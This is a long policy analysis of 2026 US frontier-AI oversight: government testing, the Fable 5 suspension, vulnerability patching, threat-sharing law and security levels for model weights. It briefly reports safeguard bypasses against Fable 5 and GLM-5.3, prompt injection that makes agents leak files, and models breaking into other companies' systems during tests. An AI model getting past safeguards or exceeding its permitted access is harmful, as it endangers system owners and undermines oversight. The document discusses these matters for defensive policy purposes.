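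A blog summary of Anthropic's statement, *Anthropic Response to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspension* (2026), says the company had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch with AISI, the US government and private firms. The ban reportedly came after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. The directive gave Anthropic no specific explanation.

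Anthropic then built a new classifier, a program that screens requests before the model answers them. Anthropic reports that in more than 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found, and that it passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the government first let Mythos 5 return to a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

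Government testing helped change a safeguard and make a model available again. But the 99% figure applies to one known technique, not to attackers who adapt. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which CIO Dive notes could hinder defensive research.

Whether the ban was justified is less clear. Android Authority reports that Amazon's results had little to do with Fable 5's advanced hacking abilities, and that other public models such as GPT-5.5 could have produced them. If so, customers lost access for 18 days for little gain in safety. CAISI's favourable view of the old safeguards also suggests they were not obviously negligent. But officials may have had classified reasons for the ban. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said only that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's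 "alignment" with American interests.

The episode gives mixed support for acting early. Months of testing before release didn't prevent an expensive repair afterwards, but Anthropic was able to make that repair in less than three weeks because it ran the model on its own servers.

### Approval in practice

Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said they sent the government a list of proposed customers and got feedback on it, but couldn't say how officials decided.

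The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that OpenAI and Anthropic would now need explicit government approval for the partners who get early access to their models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. That may be legally correct, but a company that had just seen a competitor lose its best product would have thought carefully before refusing.

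Sacks objected from the other direction, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access to the best American models departed "at our peril" from Trump's strategy for winning the AI race. His worry about delay is reasonable, but the way the government intervened did as much harm as the delay. Neither company could look up the standard its model had to meet, because the agencies hadn't finished writing the framework.

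US officials finished the voluntary framework for testing AI models by the deadline at the start of August. A White House official gave no details of the measurements or how the government would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). On 4 August, officials reviewed the framework with invited companies and decided that only participants would see it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists the participants as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

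The agencies have met the order's main deadline, but outsiders can't tell how many models the NSA has designated, how long the government has had them, or whether any test has changed a release since August.

### Who checks the testers?

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on familiar questions than on new ones. A published hacking test might also suggest methods to attackers. But neither reason explains why a hospital or a small developer can't see the rules for joining. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry fears that companies outside the briefing won't volunteer for reviews they know so little about.

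In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. If the NSA makes a mistake, nobody outside the process could notice. Liu proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from developers. Liu also wants public criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day window, but publishing the criteria wouldn't cause any delay.

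CAISI is another candidate to check the NSA's work, but it is in poor shape. The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now runs CAISI as well. CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally.

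Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen. Publishing results would be the simplest protection against softened findings, since AISI has shown that a government can release scores without revealing the test.

More money would help too, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. Fall had said in May that the new agreements would help CAISI "scale our work in the public interest". The agreements give it more models to test, but its $10 million still has to cover both staff and computing power, which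 developers buy on a far larger scale. CISA, one of the three agencies in charge of the classified tests, has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center.

### What a good test can still miss

Testers with a small budget are more likely to overlook something. If a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row, and testers may conclude that it can't carry out the attack. A criminal who makes 50 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. People may also find better ways to use the model after release, as the Amazon researchers did. Tests can therefore provide strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that it is safe.

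Testing also creates a risk of theft. If the government runs a model on its own computers, a foreign intelligence service has another copy it could steal, and a version without safeguards would be especially useful to a thief. The order requires appropriate protection against hacking and disloyal insiders. Morgan Lewis advises developers to look closely at those protections, and at what the government may do with the model and for how long. The risk is smaller if the developer keeps the weights and testers send their requests to its servers, though that may not suit classified tests.

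A model can also cause damage during a test, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta found when their models broke into other companies' systems. A government laboratory that tests hacking ability needs skilled staff to keep the model off the real internet.

The biggest gap in testing is the models that developers never submit. Developers can decline to take part, and foreign developers may never be asked. The government could get Fable 5 switched off in an evening, but as Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* points out, a company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it despite any later restrictions.

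Testing before release matters most for open-weight models. Officials discussed open models with the companies on 4 August, but Axios could not learn what they said. The order gives the government the same 30 days for these models as for hosted ones. A longer period would make more sense, at least for the few open-weight models that come close to the frontier.

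## Sharing vulnerabilities and patching before attackers catch up

Defenders who get early access to a frontier model can use it to find flaws in their software before attackers have an equally good tool. The length of this head start depends largely on how soon open-weight models catch up, because their developers can't control who uses them.

### How long the head start lasts

The research group Epoch AI estimated on 16 October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity (Lee and Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). Its Cyber ECI combines results from different cybersecurity tests into one score. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026) place it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude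 Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Epoch measured the gap back from October. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported GLM-5.3's test results in mid-August, when Z.ai was limiting access to selected security partners. The gap is four or five months if measured back from August.

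AISI compares release dates instead. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a longer simulated attack, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a closed model released in February.

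Defenders would be safer planning for four months than for seven. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Less than four months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that such models had arrived. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and GLM-5.3 scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. But attackers need only one such model, and simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

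### How much patching fits into that time

Suppose a patch is available today, and owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 60 days. The share still exposed after *t* days is ½ raised to the power *t*/60, which is 71% after 30 days and 10% after 200 days. If attackers catch up after four months (120 days), 25% of the systems are still exposed.

The assumed 60 days is close to a measured figure. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical vulnerabilities on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Using 55 days instead of 60 reduces the share exposed after 200 days from 10% to 8%.

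| Assumption | Exposed after 30 days | After 120 days | After 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners patch half the remaining systems every 60 days | 71% | 25% | 10% |
| Every 55 days, as in Verizon's data | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| Every 30 days | 50% | 6% | 1% |
| Every 60 days, but the patch takes 90 days to arrive | 100% | 71% | 28% |

Verizon also found that about 8% of the vulnerabilities were still open after a year, whereas steady halving every 55 days would leave only 1%. Some owners evidently patch very late or not at all, so the formula underestimates how many vulnerabilities stay open for a long time.

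It also assumes that someone has already found the flaw and written a patch. If that takes 90 of the 200 days, 28% of systems are still exposed at the end. To get back to 10%, owners would have to patch almost twice as fast, halving the number of exposed systems every 33 days.

Publishing a patch can also end the head start early, because attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Epoch gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A malicious web page could read files on the computer of anyone who visited it, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The researchers worked offline and couldn't do the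 same with Chrome.

Criminals also exploit flaws quickly. WordPress, the software behind many websites, released an emergency patch on 17 July. According to UT Austin's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), attackers were using the flaw it fixed about an hour and a half later. The gap between open and closed models therefore protects people mainly from undisclosed flaws. Once a patch is public, an owner who takes 60 days to install it has almost no head start.

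### Claude Mythos and the shortage of people to fix things

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to use the head start by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public and giving it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the recipients. IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing aims to reshape IT cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers.

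**Finding** flaws went very well. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older model. This step fails when nobody scans a piece of software, or when an attacker scans it first. Small suppliers are most exposed to both risks because a programme for the most important software starts with other suppliers.

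**Validating** a flaw means reproducing it and checking that an attacker could use it. Anthropic (2026) says that by 2 November its models had reported 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real. About five in six were still awaiting review.

Software maintainers can also disagree with a security firm's judgement. The maintainers may know that an attacker can't reach the faulty code, or that someone has already reported the flaw. VulnCheck, a security company, describes a batch of findings that included three false positives, one bug that wasn't a vulnerability and only one confirmed vulnerability. The batch is too small to refute the 94%, but it shows why maintainers still have to check the reports they get.

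**Private reporting** gives the maintainer time to prepare a fix. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic had also confirmed many flaws that it didn't yet have the capacity to report, and a list of them would be very useful to an attacker who stole it.

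Private reporting also makes it hard for outsiders to check a company's claims. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data was "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic's public ledger partly addresses his complaints. It lists a hash for each flaw, which is a string of characters computed from the flaw's details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match what it recorded earlier.

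Maintainers rank flaws to decide which to fix first. Anthropic's May update covered 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and that people had then checked. The reviewers agreed with the rating for 62%, so a maintainer who relied on the model's ratings would spend a lot of time on less urgent work. Rating each flaw separately can also be misleading, because a flaw's danger can depend on what other flaws exist. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes bugs that let an attacker escape from the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox displays a web page. An attacker can use these bugs only after taking over that process with another bug.

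Fixing vulnerabilities has been the biggest problem. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quoted Anthropic's dashboard figures for 22 May, which readers can compare with those for November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
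| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The backlog tripled even though the share of patched flaws doubled. Anthropic may have missed some patches, and about 60% of the new reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some may not describe real flaws. But counting errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

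In May, Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slow ones that were still open. This is why it seems inconsistent with the table.

Companies that own their code did much better. Customers of another Anthropic product used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this is largely because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

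Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that restricting these capabilities to well-meaning users was no longer possible. He was right that the restriction couldn't last, but Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws before GLM-5.3 appeared, which would have been harder if criminals had received Mythos Preview on the same day as Mozilla. The head start helped organisations with paid engineers. Many volunteer projects received a long list of flaws and too little help fixing them, so more money for maintainers would probably have done more good than access for another hundred large companies.

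### PHP2Shell and the last steps

The PHP2Shell flaws show what can happen after maintainers have written a fix. PHP is a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. According to The Hacker News, researchers at Wiz, Calif and OpenAI found two critical flaws in it. Because the flaws were in PHP itself, even a site whose own code was secure was exposed. An attacker could use them to run programs on a server without a password.

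The PHP team planned to release the patches on 21 October and the details a day later. But information about the flaws leaked on 20 October, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the earliest known attempt to exploit the flaws to 17 October. Either the information had reached attackers before the 20 October leak or someone had found the flaws independently.

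The patches arrived on time, but distribution was confusing. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed. Many servers also ran outdated versions of PHP. The patches covered four recent version lines, so anyone running an older version might have had to upgrade first, which can break a website.

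With a list of every component in a system, similar to the maps Comiter wanted for AI datasets and models, the operators could have answered their first question in minutes. Such a list is much easier to make while building the system than during an emergency.

When maintainers publish a full explanation of a flaw, they help attackers who haven't worked it out, but if they say too little, operators can't judge how urgent it is or check whether someone has already broken in. Keeping the flaw secret until the patch is ready works only if everyone who knows about it stays quiet, and the more important the software is, the more people need to know.

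Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* that the PHP team left a third flaw for a routine release because it required "a very unlikely combination" of settings. That was reasonable, since another emergency release would have distracted operators from installing the first two patches, which mattered far more.

The damage seems to have been smaller than people feared. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to patch. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, which protected them while operators were still patching. Arghire reports a wave of activity soon after the release, but security companies mostly record attempts in such cases. On 26 October SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers but no mass exploitation, though some attackers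 may have got in unnoticed.

### Who coordinates the work

Banks set up one of the first Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, or ISACs, in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged each critical sector to create one. Members send signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server, to the centre, which removes identifying details and warns the others. The banks' ISAC helped members respond when attackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic in 2012 and 2013. ISACs have delivered practical warnings for more than 25 years, but they can't write patches for suppliers' software, and the quality of their service depends on funding. The centre for state and local governments began charging members after it lost its federal funding in September 2025.

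An ISAC also covers mainly its own sector. If a hospital, a bank and a water company all use the same faulty component, three centres may each have only some of the information. The executive order of 2 June, which also provided for the voluntary testing framework, set up a clearinghouse led by the Treasury to collect such reports, check them and coordinate who fixes what first. A coordination group followed in July. The clearinghouse could reduce duplicate work among those who find flaws and direct scarce engineers to the flaws that affect the most people.

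The clearinghouse can't speed up the installation of patches by itself. Some companies will also hesitate to tell the government about a flaw before they have a patch, because intelligence agencies use unpatched flaws to spy on other countries. The NSA kept a Windows flaw for its own use for years, until someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting it. Criminals then used the tool in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier, so slow installation was also to blame. A clear rule that agencies may not use the clearinghouse's reports for spying would make companies more willing to send them.

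The Open Secure AI Alliance has its own exchange, called SAFE. An exchange run by industry may more easily win the trust of foreign companies and of open-source developers who don't want to deal with the US government. But it can't force a supplier to act. And if overworked developers have to report the same flaw separately to SAFE, the clearinghouse and an ISAC, they will have even more paperwork. The organisations could avoid this by agreeing on one format and forwarding reports to one another.

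In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a more general open letter (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). They wanted wider access to AI for defenders, global coordination and public funding for cyber defence. The letter's text, in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warns of a "limited window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reports more than 150 signatories by early September.

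In the letter, competitors agree on what the problem is. That has some value, but maintainers still need funding and patches still need to be installed. The signatories that sell AI models and security products would gain from wider defensive use of AI, though this doesn't make them wrong about the danger.

Anthropic's dashboard is a good model for judging all of these efforts because it shows the number of flaws at each step from discovery to patch. Its main omission is the number of users who have installed the patches. If the clearinghouse and SAFE published similar counts and added installation rates, Congress and their own members could see which steps were delaying fixes.

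### Legal protection and the temptation to stay silent

A company that wants to share details of an attack may worry that customers will sue it, that regulators will use the information against it, or that cooperating with a competitor will break antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, limits how regulators can use the information, and exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat information for security purposes. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know is irrelevant to the threat.

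The Act first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it about six weeks later and has since extended it for short periods, the latest of which was due to end in December 2026. Most sharing would still be legal without the Act, but a company's lawyers might want to review each report, which could take days when attackers need only 90 minutes. With short extensions, companies can't rely on the Act's protection when they sign a long-term sharing agreement. A permanent law, or one that lasts ten years as the original did, would be better.

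Antitrust fears about sharing technical details are somewhat exaggerated. Even before the Act, in 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Two AI developers can therefore exchange text that fooled their models with little antitrust risk. An agreement between them to delay a dangerous model would be riskier, because the Act's exemption doesn't allow competitors to exchange future business plans.

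The Act covers methods of defeating the controls that protect a computer system or its information. That probably includes a hidden instruction that makes an AI agent leak a customer's files, but it is less likely to include a way of getting a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, because nobody has broken into a system or taken its data. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a product's terms of service. Congress could remove this uncertainty by adding attacks on AI safeguards to the Act's definitions.

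Legal protection doesn't give a company a reason to share. In a made-up example, eleven companies each discover one attack a year. Reporting an attack costs the company $20,000 in staff time and saves each of the other ten $5,000. If everyone reports, each company spends $20,000 and saves $50,000. But a company that keeps quiet while the others report saves $50,000 and spends nothing. An exchange can discourage this by giving its fastest warnings only to members that contribute. A strict version of that rule would deny those warnings to a small hospital that has nothing to report, so the rule should apply mainly to large members.

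Participation in threat sharing can be fragile, even in the government's own system under the Act. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of threat indicators shared through the system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, although the legal protection remained in force. One reason was that a federal agency had stopped contributing. Governments can also require companies to report serious incidents, but these reports tend to arrive after the harm, and voluntary sharing is still needed for attacks that failed.

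### Do flaws in AI models fit the same process?

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center organised the workshop that Dempsey consulted in 2022, and published the results in April 2023 as *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. The participants wanted organisations to try extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI. They also recognised that a flaw in a model may not have a patch in the usual sense. Retraining a model is expensive, can make it perform worse and may leave the weakness in place.

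That advice works well for the ordinary software around a model. For example, OpenAI quickly fixed the two software flaws that CAISI's testers found in ChatGPT Agent. A flaw that lets an agent open files it shouldn't see is a familiar kind of bug. The finder can report it privately, the developer can fix it, and users are safe from it once they have the update.

Prompt injection fits this process much less well. The 90-day deadline is supposed to push a developer to release a fix, but no complete fix exists. If the finder publishes the text of an attack after 90 days, attackers can use it immediately. The same attack may also work on competitors' models, so telling only one developer leaves the others exposed.

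Severity is also harder to rank, because the same weakness might make a recruiter's tool approve a bad CV and an AI purchasing agent send money to a criminal. The developer can't give the weakness a single score without knowing what each customer lets the model do.

The suspension of Fable 5 in June shows what can happen without an agreed process. After Amazon took its findings to the Treasury Secretary, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, Trump's adviser David Sacks blamed Anthropic for declining to fix it on the government's terms. People also argue about severity in ordinary disclosure, but the developer gets a report to answer and a deadline to meet before anyone shuts down the product.

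A modified process could keep private reporting, but the finder would tell every developer whose model is likely to have the same weakness, perhaps through a clearinghouse. Developers would test their changes against the original attack and reworded versions of it. Businesses that use the models would be warned early enough to restrict what their agents can do, even if no fix was available. This warning may be the most useful part for an open-weight model, because a business can cut off an agent's access to the company bank account without waiting for the developer.

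## Protecting models from theft

A developer can patch a flaw in its software, but it can't recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. In March 2023 someone posted online the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites this leak and a later one at the French company Mistral as evidence that such losses are irreversible.

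A thief also avoids most of the cost of making a model. RAND reports an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, while running it cost less than a cent per thousand words. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but can remove its safeguards and use it without anyone watching.

The attackers best able to steal model weights work for governments. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding case as an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. States also reuse their tools. A secret flaw in Chrome might cost $500,000 to buy, but an agency that already has one can use it again for much less. States can also bribe or blackmail an employee, get an agent hired, or tamper with equipment before delivery. RAND lists 38 ways to get the weights, and a strong defence against one kind of attack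 does little to stop the others.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five Security Levels according to the attacker a system should withstand. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The time estimates in the table come from Gekker and colleagues, who gave none for the two lowest levels.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures | Time needed |
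|---|---|---|---|
| SL-1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training | – |
| SL-2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for reporting flaws | – |
| SL-3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence | About 1 year |
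| SL-4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs, four independent layers | 2–3 years |
| SL-5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers | At least 5 years, with government help |

The limit on outgoing data works because frontier models are so large. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabit per second, a thief would need about 185 days to copy them. But a busy chatbot might need 30 times that capacity to send its answers to customers, and a thief who could use all of it would need only six days. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, with some considering them very useful and others expecting them to either fail or badly disrupt legitimate use.

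Multiple layers of security matter because any one of them can fail. If an attacker had a one-in-three chance of getting past each layer, they would get past two layers 11% of the time and past eight about 0.015% of the time. These figures assume that the layers fail independently. An administrator with too much access, or a forgotten copy of the weights on another server, could make several layers fail at once.

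In 2024 RAND said SL-5 was not yet possible, partly because nobody had developed all the necessary equipment. Its experts mostly agreed about SL-1 and SL-2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL-3 would stop any attacker, and others thought nothing could seriously hinder the strongest states. The levels are therefore more useful for finding gaps in a developer's defences than for guaranteeing that those defences will hold.

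### When the work has to start

If the estimates are right, a developer that starts in January 2027 could reach SL-3 around January 2028, SL-4 between January 2029 and January 2030, and SL-5 in January 2032 at the earliest. Thiergart and colleagues consider SL-5 most important for a developer close to fully automating AI research, and note that OpenAI expected to have automated researchers by 2028. To reach SL-5 by January 2028, a developer would have had to start by January 2023, about a month after ChatGPT came out.

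The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit behind Thiergart and colleagues' draft, is more optimistic. It wants developers to be able to reach SL-5 by 2028 or 2029. It aims to have the slow work done in advance, so that a developer could switch to full SL-5 security within six months of deciding to. The two timetables are not fully independent, because people from the security company Irregular helped with both. Both timetables are also expert judgements about something no AI developer has done.

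Even so, the reasons for the long lead times are convincing. A developer can't quickly add radio shielding to a finished building, and chipmakers need years to design new security features. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for some of their protection, and that commercial designs generally aren't meant to stop an attacker who has the hardware. A developer that wants better chips in 2030 has to persuade the manufacturer while it is still designing them. AI may speed up the software work, but it will speed up construction less.

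Preparing new data centres for SL-5 is one of the strongest cases for acting early, because a retrofit may not be available in time at any price. A developer could prepare the building now and wait to adopt the most disruptive measures, such as cutting off the network, so the case for early action doesn't require every developer to isolate its models now. Suppose (with invented numbers) that making a new data centre ready for SL-5 adds $300 million to its cost, and the developer has a one-in-four chance of needing that protection. The extra work is worth paying for if needing the protection and not having it would cost more than $1.2 billion.

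### How well developers protect their models now

Developers don't say publicly which of RAND's levels they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, confirmed this and said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. Any developer that allows weights to be kept there would fail SL-2. Gekker and colleagues estimated that reaching SL-3 would take a year, which also suggests that, in early 2026, they didn't think developers had reached that level.

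Anthropic has been more specific than most. In May 2025 it said its newest model had more than 100 security controls, including early limits on outgoing data, designed mainly to stop skilled non-state attackers. That is close to the goal of SL-3, though only someone with inside access could check whether the controls met it.

On 26 October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents exploited other companies' software, which Anthropic used for tasks such as sales and administration. The agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they never reached its source code or model weights.

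The companies disagree about how serious this was. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Washington Post that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's software before turning to the other companies' products. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Cathedral benefits from alarming findings because it sells security tools, while Anthropic benefits from playing them down. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, includes a more independent opinion from Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition. He read Cathedral's report and thought it had found a significant problem. He said that outside software is a risk for every company, but that Anthropic could have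 managed its suppliers better.

The break-in is weak evidence that anyone could steal Anthropic's weights, since access to salary records doesn't necessarily give access to the weights. It is better evidence of a gap in supplier security. At SL-3, suppliers should be as secure as the developer.

The other incident happened inside OpenAI's offices, where on 30 September the company found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. OpenAI installed a camera, which, according to the FBI, filmed an engineer checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations or trying to, but the criminal complaint doesn't explain what he wanted to do with any recordings. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it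 had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Neither incident is known to have exposed weights, but both involved conversations about how a company builds its models. This know-how is harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) explains that a person can pass on a valuable technique in a brief conversation, or learn it by glancing at a screen. It recommends dividing research into compartments so that few people know a whole method. If know-how is stolen, the developer still has some protection because the rival has to train its own model, which it wouldn't need to do with stolen weights.

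### What government could add

National security agencies could help a developer reach SL-5 in several ways, each with its own costs.

The government could provide secure sites. Gekker and colleagues see the Energy Department's national laboratories as a natural place to start because they already guard nuclear materials and secrets. The government might pay for a guarded building and charge rent, while developers bought their own chips. The developers would give up some control over who enters the building, what equipment they install and how quickly they can change it.

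Existing work with the national laboratories is mainly about using AI for science and defence. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 for AI partnerships between the laboratories and industry. These partnerships can give thieves more ways in, because data moves between organisations with uneven security. CSIS also describes a more dangerous possibility, in which foreign hackers break in to steal a commercial model and officials mistake the theft for spying on nuclear weapons and retaliate much more strongly.

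Counterintelligence would help developers before a theft, because an agency could tell them that a foreign service was trying to recruit their employees or had compromised a supplier. Taxpayers would pay for most of this work, but developers would need some staff with security clearances and would have to share information about their employees. An agency protecting its sources may give a warning too vague to act on, and a mistaken warning could ruin an innocent person's career. In the OpenAI case, the company found the recorder and identified a suspect before calling the FBI, but a state's agent might be more careful. CSIS wants the government to classify frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, partly so that the companies get more intelligence and faster help after an attack.

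Government teams could also attack a developer's defences as an exercise. They know methods that private testers don't, and can show the developer which of its expensive protections would fail. The agency would pay for its team and the developer for the repairs. The developer would have to reveal its weaknesses to people who might want to keep a newly discovered flaw secret and use it for spying, so both sides should agree beforehand that the agency will report everything it finds. Agencies also worry that using a secret tool in an exercise might expose it.

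### Vetting employees

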